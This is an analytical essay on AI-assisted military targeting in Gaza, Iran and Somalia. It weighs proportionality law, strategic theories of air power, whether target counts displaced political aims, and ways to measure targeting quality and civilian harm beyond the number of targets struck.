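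In practice, harm varies from target to target, and nobody can score military advantage in points. Targets also depend on each other, so the last bridge over a river may be worth more than the first four together. The model also leaves out injuries, damaged homes, the soldiers and civilians on the attacker's own side whom a strike might save, and the length of the war. If the fighting would otherwise kill 20 civilians a day, 400 extra strikes that ended the war more than ten days sooner would save more civilians than the extra 200 they killed. This is a serious argument for a high rate of strikes, but a planner would struggle to count a shorter war as a concrete and direct advantage of striking any one of those targets.

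By Lambeth's account, NATO's planners in the Kosovo war chose some aimpoints largely because they were far from people's homes. The value of the targets fell, but so did the expected harm to civilians, so these strikes may have been wasteful without being disproportionate. Even so, under Article 52 of the protocol, an object is a military target only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A shed with no military value is therefore not a lawful target, even if nobody lives nearby.

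In Gaza the army permitted more civilian harm for less valuable targets. It began to attack junior militants at home, and it accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a strike on one of them, when it had previously accepted none in most strikes. The army's defenders could reply that the same junior militant was worth more on 7 October than a month earlier, because an invasion was under way. That is a fair point about the first days and about men who were fighting, but it is weaker for someone asleep at home two weeks later whom software had picked out, perhaps wrongly. If one name in four is wrong, as with the names added when the threshold is first lowered in the invented Lavender example, the army can also expect a quarter less advantage from each strike.

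There is good evidence from Gaza, and some from Kosovo, that forces moved on to less valuable targets when they wanted more targets. Nobody has published a target list that shows both the expected advantage and the expected harm for each target, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whether the software is to blame

The ICRC holds that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that decision-support software can inform this judgment but must not replace it. It worries that people under stress tend to trust a machine over other sources, and that one tool's mistake can pass into the next tool that uses its results. Someone may then approve an attack because the software recommended it, without judging whether it is lawful. The ICRC wants commanders to check such recommendations against all the other intelligence they have, especially when they plan an attack in advance and have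 time.

It also describes ways software could protect civilians, for example by tracking where they are, recognising protective emblems or helping planners choose a less destructive weapon. Armies are building up data to help identify targets, but it isn't clear that they are investing as much in data on people and places they must not attack. There was a similar gap in the data behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in an early version of Habsora, which engineers trained without examples of rejected targets.

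Some lawyers dispute the ICRC's starting point. They read Article 57 as requiring a certain analysis without saying that a human must carry it out, so a machine that did it equally well would satisfy the law. This is plausible for verifying that a vehicle is a tank or predicting how far a blast will reach, but harder to accept for judging whether civilian harm would be "excessive". Software could apply a rule for how many lives a given military gain justifies, but people would first have to choose that rule, because the treaty doesn't supply one.

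Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, two scholars of international law, argue that governments have concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected the software that recommends targets to people. They are mainly concerned that, although a person still makes the decision, more recommendations delivered faster can wear down that person's ability to exercise judgment and take precautions. Their argument applies even to accurate software, since a correct list of militants does not show who else is in a militant's house.

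Mimran and Dahan rely on the later checks in the army's target room. Schmitt has argued that the law does not forbid such tools in themselves and that much depends on how people use them. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, similarly argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, since some organisations make up for weak technology while others waste good technology.

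These positions differ mostly over what happens in practice, and the armies hold nearly all the evidence about that. Dorsey and Bo could accept that careful later checks would answer much of their objection, and Mimran and Dahan would presumably agree that a check is worthless if nobody has time to do it.

In "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz challenge the claim that machines will make war more humane because they feel no anger or fear. They point out that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and unemotional. The article is about autonomous weapons, which they argue weaken the moral agency of those who kill and encourage people to devalue those they target. Elliott quotes them as writing of systems like Lavender and Habsora that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome".

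The officer who trusted Lavender more than he trusted a grieving soldier took the opposite view, and in some cases he was surely right. A soldier who wants revenge may mistake civilians for militants. But an angry person gets tired, and some people hesitate when they have to decide about a particular family, while a procedure that turns the same decision into a number can keep the same pace all night. Renic and Schwarz's argument is weaker if they mean that the purpose of every such system is to expand targeting, because the same software can shorten a list if someone uses it to find reasons to remove targets.

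### When a longer list spares civilians

The best argument for producing many candidate targets is that a commander can then choose the ones whose attack would harm civilians least. Article 57 requires this choice when several targets offer a similar military advantage. A longer list also makes it easier to delay a strike. If the crew has another target tonight, it can wait to strike a militant's house until his family has gone out.

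Suppose an army has 600 candidate targets of equal military value. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike is 0.1 for the first 200 targets, 0.5 for the next 200, and 0.9 for the last 200.

| How the army uses the list | Strikes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| It needs 200 strikes and picks the least harmful | 200 | 20 |
| It needs 200 strikes and ignores the differences | 200 | 100 |
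| It strikes everything on the list | 600 | 300 |

The same list can lead to 20 expected deaths or 300. The longer list helps only if the number of strikes depends on something other than the list's length, such as what the commander needs for a particular operation. The candidates must also be real alternatives. Ten ammunition stores that supply the same front may be alternatives to one another, but striking a radar does not stop a rocket launcher that is about to fire. If the army returns the following week to strike the other 400, it has only postponed the harm.

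The commander also needs estimates accurate enough to distinguish between candidate targets. If phone data puts two people in every building of a neighbourhood, he cannot use the list to choose between them. Even with better data, many of the lowest estimates will be too low, so choosing those targets will spare fewer people than the table suggests.

In 1999, NATO's planners used their long target list partly to find aimpoints away from homes. In Gaza, by contrast, Israel used new targets to keep the bombing going. In Iran, American forces reportedly left a fifth of their list unstruck. They may have spared some of those targets because of the people nearby, but no official has given that as a reason.

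## Whether target counts displace political purpose

Every strike in a campaign can be lawful while the campaign achieves nothing the government wanted. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that war continues policy by other means. A government uses force to get something, such as a withdrawal, a change of policy or an end to rocket fire. By this standard, striking 13,000 targets is progress only if somebody can explain how it should bring about what the government wants. Without that explanation, nobody can say whether 300 targets a day is too many or too few.

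### Three explanations and the rate each calls for

The simplest explanation of how strikes serve a political purpose is attrition, in which they wear down the enemy's forces until too few are left to fight. The daily rate matters a great deal here, because those forces shrink only if the enemy loses them faster than it replaces them. But a count of targets struck doesn't show whether they are shrinking unless it is paired with an estimate of replacements.

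Denial means preventing the enemy from carrying out the plan it relies on. An army preparing an invasion needs bridges, fuel and reserves that can move, so hitting 50 bridges and fuel lorries in the two days before it attacks may do more to stop the invasion than hitting 500 barracks over two months.

Coercion aims to make the enemy's leaders give in while they can still fight. Their decision depends largely on what they expect to happen next, so a high strike rate can even be a disadvantage, because an attacker that has struck nearly everything worth striking has little left to threaten. *'Bombing to Win' at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) describes one version, "risk", in which the attacker raises the pressure gradually to give the other side time to respond. Striking 1,000 targets on the first day would defeat that purpose. Another version, decapitation, aims at leaders and communications,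 and the first few strikes matter most. Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior security figures in under a minute, according to Ynet's *Is Iran's 'target bank' running out?*, but the regime survived and his son now leads it.

The best-known study of these methods is *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the American political scientist Robert Pape. It argues that air power coerces best through denial, which means attacking the enemy's military strategy rather than its economy, people or leaders. *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape's later restatement, bases this on 40 air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. He found that bombing civilians or the civilian economy rarely, if ever, made a government concede, and that killing leaders rarely did.

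Pape's comparison of American bombing campaigns in Vietnam gives a reason for their success or failure that a count of targets struck would not have shown. From 1965 to 1968, in Rolling Thunder, American aircraft bombed military and industrial sites across North Vietnam to make it end the insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972 two very similar campaigns, Linebacker I and II, helped bring the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations in the South for several years, although they killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage than Rolling Thunder. Pape attributes the difference to the North's change from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to stop, to a large conventional invasion, which bombing and South Vietnamese troops could defeat together.

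Venable and Lukasik summarise several objections to Pape. John Warden, a retired colonel who favours decapitation, replied that many wars are about more than territory, so defeating an army in the field may not settle them. Barry Watts thought Pape's view of war was too linear and left too little room for chance and friction. That objection applies to any formula that turns strikes into results. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued from the Kosovo war that Pape gave strategic bombing too little credit for reinforcing other pressures.

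Venable and Lukasik themselves object to how he scores the cases. He counts bombing as a success only if the enemy gives in long before complete defeat. The bombing of Germany therefore counts as a failure, although it made the ground war easier, and the historian Adam Tooze found that attacks on the German economy and transport after September 1944 had immediate and devastating effects. The criticism is fair, and it means strikes on factories can also be a form of denial. But the dispute is about which targets matter and how. Venable and Lukasik want air power judged solely by what it contributes to political objectives, a stricter standard than any count of targets.

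### When a high rate can win

The case for treating speed as strategy is strongest against an enemy with many weapons and the means to replace them. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 rocket launchers, each firing one rocket a day, and can repair or replace 50 launchers a day. If the attacker destroys launchers at a steady rate above 50 a day, then:

days until none are left = 1,000 ÷ (launchers destroyed per day − 50)

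| Launchers destroyed per day | Change in the enemy's stock per day | Days until none are left | Rockets fired in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +10 | Never | No limit |
| 60 | −10 | 100 | About 50,000 |
| 150 | −100 | 10 | About 5,000 |

At 40 a day, the attacker can announce an impressive total every week while the enemy grows stronger. Raising the rate from 60 to 150 cuts the number of rockets by nine-tenths. A commander who demands a higher rate in this example has a sound theory of how to win, and can test it by watching whether the rocket fire falls. The example makes the theory look a little better than it is, because the last launchers are usually the hardest to find and the rate would drop. The example also works only if the force counts launchers separately from everything else it hits.

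Speed also matters when the enemy is moving. If 600 vehicles have to cross a river to support an offensive, destroying 300 of them during the crossing may stop the offensive, while destroying 300 over the following two months probably won't.

The 1991 Gulf War is Pape's model of success. By his figures, six weeks of air strikes killed over 30,000 Iraqi soldiers, led another 100,000 to desert, and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment behind the front. The Iraqis could neither fill the gaps in their lines nor bring up reserves when the ground attack came. The equipment losses come to about 60 a day, far below the headline figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but Iraq's plan depended on that equipment. A list of targets struck would also have left out the deserters, who outnumbered the dead by about three to one.

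More recent wars also support the case for speed. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes how drones and accurate long-range weapons drove Armenia's largely mechanised forces from the battlefield in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. It describes the war in Ukraine as a huge artillery duel in which neither side could hope to advance far quickly. The side that finds and hits targets faster has an advantage in such a duel, though it may still not win quickly if the other side can keep replacing its losses.

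These successes depended on the kind of enemy. Tira (2017), writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, thinks long-range fire has a good chance of destroying many targets when the enemy uses vehicles in the open, and less chance against forces that are dug in or fighting in a city. He adds that it is very hard to predict whether such fire will achieve the strategic objective.

### Israel's "Operational Concept for Victory"

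The Israeli army went further than most in making speed part of its theory of victory. Months after Aviv Kochavi took command in 2019, he gathered the General Staff for a four-day seminar on what victory is and who defines it, according to the Middle East Forum's *Dusty Drawers or Decisive Wars*. The "Operational Concept for Victory" came out of discussions like this one, and the army meant to put it into practice through a multi-year plan called Momentum.

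Under the Momentum plan, victory meant the "rapid destruction of enemy capabilities", and no longer just getting ground forces to the ends of the arrows on a map, JNS reports. The Israeli journalist Yaakov Lappin described it as "the maximum number of enemy capabilities destroyed in the shortest period of time", with as few casualties as possible, and said that the closer a result came to this, the more decisive the victory. Read literally, this makes victory a rate. But the wording is Lappin's, and Samaan's *'Decisive Victory' and Israel's Quest for a New Military Strategy* notes that the official documents aren't public. It does quote Kochavi saying that the heart of the plan was "increasing lethality in quantity and precision".

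The reasoning behind the definition resembles the launcher example. Israel's enemies in Gaza and Lebanon fire rockets at its towns, so Israel suffers each day that their launchers survive. If destroying the launchers stops the fire, destroying them at a high rate serves a purpose that Israeli voters would recognise.

However, the army wanted a high rate before it adopted this theory. Its 2015 strategy set the goal of striking thousands of targets a day in a war, according to the introduction to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Original English Translation of the 2015 Gadi Eisenkot IDF Strategy*. Samaan notes that the 2015 doctrine accepted that such campaigns could only weaken the enemy, not destroy it. The aim later grew to destroying the enemy's capabilities. A high rate could sensibly serve either aim, but it is a little suspicious that the demand for quantity stayed much the same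 after such a large change in aim.

Brigadier General Eran Ortal was one of the concept's main advocates, though he is sometimes taken for a critic. He headed the Dado Center, where the army develops its operational ideas. He objected to the earlier limited campaigns, which the army called deterrence operations. He argues in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Going on the Attack* (2022) that these campaigns worked like an inoculation, giving the enemy small doses of Israeli power and time to adapt. In an earlier article, he and Tamir Yadai, another officer, described how these operations usually went. The air force opened with a strike that killed a senior commander, the government decided to continue, and the army then struggled to keep up the pressure while the enemy recovered, according to the Middle East Forum's *IDF Tactics*.

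In *Turn On the Light, Extinguish the Fire*, Ortal (2022) also denied that the army could stop rocket fire with intelligence and long-range strikes alone. He pointed out that Hamas declared victory in May 2021 even though Israel had intercepted 90 percent of its rockets. He thought intelligence gathered before a war would never be enough against an enemy organised around hiding from aircraft. But that enemy has to show itself to fire, and emptying a multiple-barrel launcher takes at least half a minute. Ortal wanted troops nearby, with sensors and missiles, to destroy the launcher in that time. This demands great speed, but success would be measured by how much the enemy could still fire, and a long list of targets prepared in peacetime would count for little.

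Other Israelis were harsher. Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, called the reform a "PR stunt, no more", and told Samaan that changes of this kind take years, if not decades. Yet he and Yuval Bazak wrote for JISS, a Jerusalem think tank, that the army indisputably needed a new doctrine. Eado Hecht, who teaches at the army's staff college, thought the reform was more marketing than a real concept of operations. Samaan's own criticisms are more useful because they identify two assumptions in the concept, that Israel knows where most of the enemy's weapons are and that it decides when the fighting starts and stops. Faster targeting may help Israel locate weapons, but it doesn't give Israel control over when a war begins or ends.

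In INSS's *Has the IDF Changed?*, a scathing 2022 review of Ortal's book, Ofer Shelah wrote that Israel no longer defined any achievement in battle except "quiet", and that the enemy decides when there will be quiet. He thought it particularly egregious to assume that new technology had solved this problem. According to *How the Weak Deter the Strong*, a study of the conflict in Gaza, Hamas had also adopted a definition of victory under which an attack could succeed even if it missed. Intercepting its rockets therefore could not stop Hamas from claiming success, which it could keep doing until it had almost nothing left to launch.

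The war that began in October 2023 was a severe but imperfect test of these ideas, because it started with a surprise attack that the army had not planned for. In *Can Terror Armies Be Tactically Defeated Through Ground Maneuver?*, a Dado Center study, Perl (2025) found repeated reports that the army had defeated Hamas formations that it later had to return and fight again. Perl also credits the army with defeating Hezbollah in the same war. In Gaza, at least, capabilities counted as destroyed often came back, and the count doesn't reflect this unless someone later subtracts them.

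### Why cheaper predictions make aims matter more

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses an argument from economics to explain why AI makes human judgment more important in war. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the paper, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgment about what to do based on one's goals and values, and an action. Machine learning makes predictions much easier to produce. When something becomes easier to produce, people use more of it, and whatever they need alongside it becomes more valuable. Wider use of predictions therefore raises the value of good data and clear judgment.

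Software may correctly predict that a shape under a net is a rocket launcher, but it cannot determine from the picture whether destroying launchers is the aim of the war.

The argument becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose a force can strike 300 targets a day. If its analysts find only 300, it can strike them all, and two commanders with completely different aims would send their aircraft to the same places. If software finds 3,000, each commander must pick one in ten. If their aims have nothing to do with each other, their two lists will share only about 30 targets:

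300 × (300 ÷ 3,000) = 30

A vague aim did less damage when targets were scarce, because there were few to choose from. When there are plenty, the choice among them decides what the campaign accomplishes, and a headquarters with no clear aim will choose by some other standard, such as which target files are ready.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect reliance on AI to bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and chronic controversy, because good data and clear judgment may be missing in war. Their theory explains why judgment becomes more valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone will supply more of it. An army can instead spend its money on whatever is getting cheaper, as Israel's Unit 8200 arguably did when it hired engineers and cut Arabic specialists.

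As of 2026, language models help officers develop courses of action, which makes judgment about means somewhat easier. A program can compare ways of closing a port once somebody has decided to close it. Comparing closure with negotiation requires knowing how much the government values each result, and officials often haven't agreed on that. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with Clausewitz's warning that no model of the art of war can support a commander at all times, which is a good reason to doubt that software will relieve commanders of the choice.

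### The charge that leaders mistook speed for victory

In November 2026 Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applied a similar criticism to the war with Iran. He told O'Connor that armed forces use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't address the bigger question of whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success. Leaders, he argued, "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale didn't bring victory. He thought an excessive focus on the number of targets struck had damaged the chance of a meaningful victory.

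Feldstein had earlier told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that "scale" set this war apart, particularly in AI targeting. Others had made the criticism during the bombing. Two weeks into the war, when the American total stood at 6,000 targets, the speakers on ChinaTalk's *Iran*, a podcast episode with Shashank Joshi of The Economist, compared it to the body counts of the Vietnam War, when American officers reported enemy dead as a sign of progress. They argued that systems like Maven can produce target banks on an industrial scale "without a theory of victory". The comparison is apt because neither number measured how close the other side was to giving in. It is also a little harsh, since a photograph can confirm a wrecked launcher more easily than a body count could confirm who the dead were.

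The best evidence for Feldstein's argument is what the allies bombed as the war went on. By the 17th day, Ynet reported, Israel's targets seemed to be getting less important and disagreements about them were growing. The air force had just struck the aircraft Khamenei had used before his death, at an airport it had already bombed nearly two weeks earlier. Prime Minister Netanyahu had defined the war's central objectives as damaging Iran's ballistic missile programme and its nuclear capabilities. About 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium still lay buried at Isfahan, and Iran had shown that it could restore its missile production. Ynet judged that none of the recent efforts, including the American strikes on Iran's navy, was directly tied to Netanyahu's objectives.

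Ortal, by then in the reserves, gave Ynet a different account of the same strikes. If the aim was to bring down the regime, he said, success did not depend on how many targets Israel struck, because there was no list of targets whose destruction would make the regime fall. The bombing was meant to weaken the regime's cohesion and its commanders' resolve, and to give ordinary Iranians confidence. For that purpose, where the bombs landed mattered less than whether people saw them land. He admitted that nobody knew whether this would work, but he favoured continuing as long as there was a chance.

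His account gives the strikes a political purpose, but one so loose that, as he acknowledged, almost any object on Iranian soil could become a target. Planners can't use an aim that broad to decide when to stop, and it makes a high target count easy to reach and nearly meaningless.

Feldstein doesn't name the leaders who confused speed with victory, or cite an order or meeting in which they did so. The strikes haven't been enough to settle the war, but that doesn't show what anyone expected of them. Admiral Cooper reportedly advised stopping the July strikes when the target list ran short, which suggests that at least one senior officer understood the difference between speed and victory.

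### Whether leaders lacked an aim to begin with

Target counts can displace a political purpose only if leaders had one. They may instead have started the war without a clear aim, or with conflicting aims, and cited the number of targets because they had nothing better to report.

American history gives this rival explanation some support. O'Connor notes that shifting objectives contributed to indecisive results in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite overwhelming American firepower. None of those wars began with anything like Maven. The shortage of targets isn't new either. An air force general in Korea and a defense secretary during the war in Afghanistan made remarks similar to Cooper's. The war scholar Matthew Ford, writing in The Spectator, argues that President Trump's definition of victory is whatever he says it is. If so, a target count could hardly have displaced that definition.

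The figures officials chose to publish are consistent with this explanation. On 8 April the White House issued a tally of the 13,000 targets, which included more than 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These categories make up about 38 percent of the total and give some idea of what the strikes were for, which the total alone does not. But 1,450 industrial targets could be most of Iran's arms industry or a small part of it, and the number doesn't show whether the factories are working again.

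On the other hand, Defense Secretary Hegseth had called the American goals "laser-focused" two days into the war, and Netanyahu's two objectives were reasonably specific. Displacement is one plausible explanation when strikes drift away from a stated objective, and an unannounced change of aim is another. Ynet suspected something like the unannounced change, since the later targets made more sense if Israel was now trying to undermine the regime.

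A lack of political aims and a supply of targets may also reinforce each other. When the Israeli air force ran out of valuable targets in earlier Gaza wars, the government had to choose between stopping, sending in troops and bombing less valuable targets. Software that refills the target bank lets leaders put off that choice. This can happen without anyone being obsessed with numbers, as long as carrying on is easier than deciding what the war is for.

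On the present evidence, a missing or shifting aim looks like the better explanation for the American government's conduct in Iran, mainly because earlier governments had the same trouble without AI. Displacement has more support in the Israeli army, which wrote fast destruction into its definition of victory, though Shelah's complaint suggests that the government had left a gap for the army to fill. Dated records of decisions could test both judgments:

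| Record | If counting displaced the aim | If the aim was missing first |
|---|---|---|
| Orders written before the first strike | They name a political result and explain how the strikes should produce it | They name no result, or several that conflict |
| Assessments sent to leaders during the war | Early ones discuss effects on the enemy, and later ones mostly give totals | They give totals from the start, and staff ask what else they should report |
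| Choices between targets | Planners pass over a slow, important target to keep the daily number up | Planners have no agreed reason to prefer one target to another |
| Replies to news that the strikes aren't working | Leaders ask for more targets | Leaders announce a new aim that fits what the force has already struck |

The date of any statement of war aims is essential, because a government can write one to fit what it achieved after the war is over. Private papers are also better evidence than press briefings. A president may cite 13,000 targets in public but ask about oil tankers and uranium in private meetings, in which case the count was publicity and did not displace his political aims. Minutes of those meetings would show which figures he asked for and whether they changed any decisions.

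## What could be measured besides the number of targets

A headquarters that raises its daily total of approved targets from 120 to 240 can't tell from the total whether the extra targets are as sound as the earlier ones. It needs other measures, taken the same way before and after the rise. Staff could game all of them, though some much more easily than others.

### What reviewers reject

The share of candidate targets that reviewers reject is easy to measure. It requires a log of each candidate, the decision and the reason, which the headquarters running the review either keeps already or could easily start. But the share is hard to interpret on its own. If rejections fall from 20 percent to 5 percent after new software arrives, the candidates may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the files.

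The share is also easy to fake, since a reviewer whose boss expects 10 percent can reject every tenth file. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 100 that are wrong:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Wrong candidates caught | Wrong candidates approved | Error rate among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 80 | 20 of 900 | 2.2 percent |
| Random | 100 | About 10 | About 90 of 900 | 10 percent |

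Both reviewers report a 10 percent rejection rate, but the random one has achieved nothing except to throw out about 90 sound targets.

A headquarters could instead plant files with known faults, such as a clinic still labelled as a military site, and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. People outside the headquarters would have to write the planted files and keep the timing secret, because staff who expect a test will read more carefully than usual. They would also need a foolproof way to withdraw a planted file before anybody plans a strike on it. The test would cover only the faults its designers thought of, but reviewers who rejected files at random would fail it.

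### How long a decision takes

Measuring the time from detection to decision requires only two timestamps, which targeting software can record automatically. The headquarters, and perhaps its contractor, would have them. Speed matters far more against a launcher that is about to move than against a warehouse, so a single average covering both is of little use.

Staff can make the process look faster by starting the clock late, for example when an analyst accepts a detection instead of when the sensor recorded it. The time a person spends examining the evidence is more informative, because a demand for more targets is likely to shorten it. But a required minimum wouldn't help much, since an analyst can satisfy a five-minute rule by leaving the file open without reading it.

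### How old the evidence is

Measuring the age of the data behind a target requires recording when a person last confirmed each fact the target depends on. Intelligence agencies hold most of these dates. According to Livingstone, sources told CNN that the outdated intelligence on the school in Minab came from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The age of the oldest essential fact in a target file is a better warning than the average age of its facts. A file might contain a photograph of a roof taken this morning and a ten-year-old judgment about who uses the building, and the average age would be only five years. Staff could still defeat this measure by attaching a new photograph to every old file and marking the file as current without looking at the photograph. To make this harder, analysts could have to describe on the form what they saw in the photograph, and auditors could check some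 of the descriptions. Even then, a recent fact can be wrong. For example, Israeli software confused bombs with watermelons.

### Errors that an audit finds

In a blind audit, a second team reviews files without knowing their dates. The team needs complete files, including the rejected candidates and the intelligence available at the time. Armed forces rarely show these files to outsiders, though an inspector general's staff can have the necessary clearances.

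Such an audit would take less work than one might expect. With the usual statistical settings (an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm), the sample from each period is roughly:

files = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If the error rate rose from 5 percent to 10 percent, p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.10, so the auditors need about 430 files from each period, or 860 in all. At half an hour per file, the audit would take about 430 hours, which is less than six working days for a team of ten, the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts. Detecting a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent would take more than five times as many files.

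The easiest way to game an audit is to define "error" narrowly. A Pentagon investigation acknowledged that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child, but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures, according to an Intercept article carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023). An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed procedures would have passed that strike, so auditors also need to check whether the target matched its description in the file.

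A military can't assess its targeting software unless it records where the software was used. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said machine learning had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had contributed. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The American assessments of civilian harm that Airwars has reviewed don't examine the targeting technology. Adding a field to the strike record for whether the software was used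 would fix this for future strikes with almost no effort.

### Civilian harm per strike in Somalia

In a study published on 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to measure harm before and after the U.S. military began using AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses a date from Katrina Manson's book, December 2017, for when Maven's computer-vision models came into use at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. The Intercept published its version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

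The study compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the counts and the shares of strikes below. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
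| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up by a third |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by at least 40 percent |

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60:

153 × (25 ÷ 64) ≈ 60

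So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the higher number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. The evidence for the increase in deaths per strike is weak. The shares in the table imply about nine harmful strikes out of 64 in the earlier period and at least 31 out of 153 in the later one. If the risk of a strike being harmful had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

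The larger difficulty is that the rules also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing whom to target "changed dramatically". Shabibi also lists lower-level approval of strikes and wider use of contractors among the possible causes. She concedes that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

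The looser rules began about nine months before Maven arrived, so they were in force for more than a third of the "before" period. Airwars could learn more by splitting that period at March 2017. If strikes had already become more frequent and deadlier by that autumn, Maven could not have started the rise, though it might have added to it. A comparison with a country where the rules loosened but Maven wasn't in use would also help.

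Shabibi justifiably writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the study provides none. But harm might have risen even more without the software, and because of the missing records, neither an improvement nor a failure would be visible.

The article also describes a case from Syria in which Maven did what its designers wanted. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. An accuracy score would count the detection as correct because there was a vehicle.

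Bot Mutiny notes that the Intercept article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians, and the part of its statement quoted there does not dispute the figures. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had claimed years earlier that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

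### Who counts the dead

Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the US campaign has killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five civilian deaths. Any rate of harm per strike therefore depends mostly on whose count is used. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can be mistaken or partisan, while the military has video of the strike but often nobody on the ground.

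A force can lower its official rate by making harm hard to report. For more than a decade, Somalis had no direct way to report casualties to Africa Command, until it opened a web portal in June 2020. The Intercept (2021) pointed out that the portal is of little use to anyone without internet access. According to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026), the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025, saying the new administration was finalising its policy. It had not resumed by 1 December 2026 (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026).

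Striking empty buildings also lowers the rate of deaths per strike. If American forces had added 100 strikes on empty sheds to the 153 strikes in the later period, the minimum would have fallen to 0.31 deaths per strike, below the level before Maven, but the same 79 people would have died. So the total number of deaths has to appear next to the rate, and strikes on houses should be listed separately from strikes on open ground.

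### What a strike achieved

Assessing military effect requires images, intercepted messages and sometimes interviews with prisoners, collected over weeks or months. The attacking force's intelligence staff hold most of this material, and they may be assessing strikes on targets that they or their colleagues chose. They can judge the results generously, or report the physical damage without saying whether the enemy repaired it.

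Enemy activity is harder to manipulate than the number of targets, at least when people outside the force can count it. Residents of a city notice how many rockets land, and Britain's maritime monitoring centre counts attacks on ships near Iran independently of Central Command's assessment of its strikes. A lull may mean that the strikes worked or that the enemy is saving its weapons.

### Lewis's argument

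Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk has more to do with "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than with whether a person or a machine decides. He argued that unless someone assesses the effects of operations that use AI, nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse, or learn from mistakes.

His complaint that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent harm follows from this, because an army that hasn't studied its mistakes won't know which features to order. The research organisation CNA, where Lewis founded a centre on AI, reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out what caused the harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) describes a pilot who connected information about a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly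 troops. A software developer who knows that this mix-up recurs can build a warning for it, but wouldn't learn about it from an order for "faster targeting".

Lewis is probably right about the order of importance, even though checking the outcome of a strike doesn't help the people already killed, and an army can ignore a good assessment. Armies have argued for years over whether human approval is meaningful, and a record of outcomes would provide much of the missing evidence.

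### The American plan and its cuts

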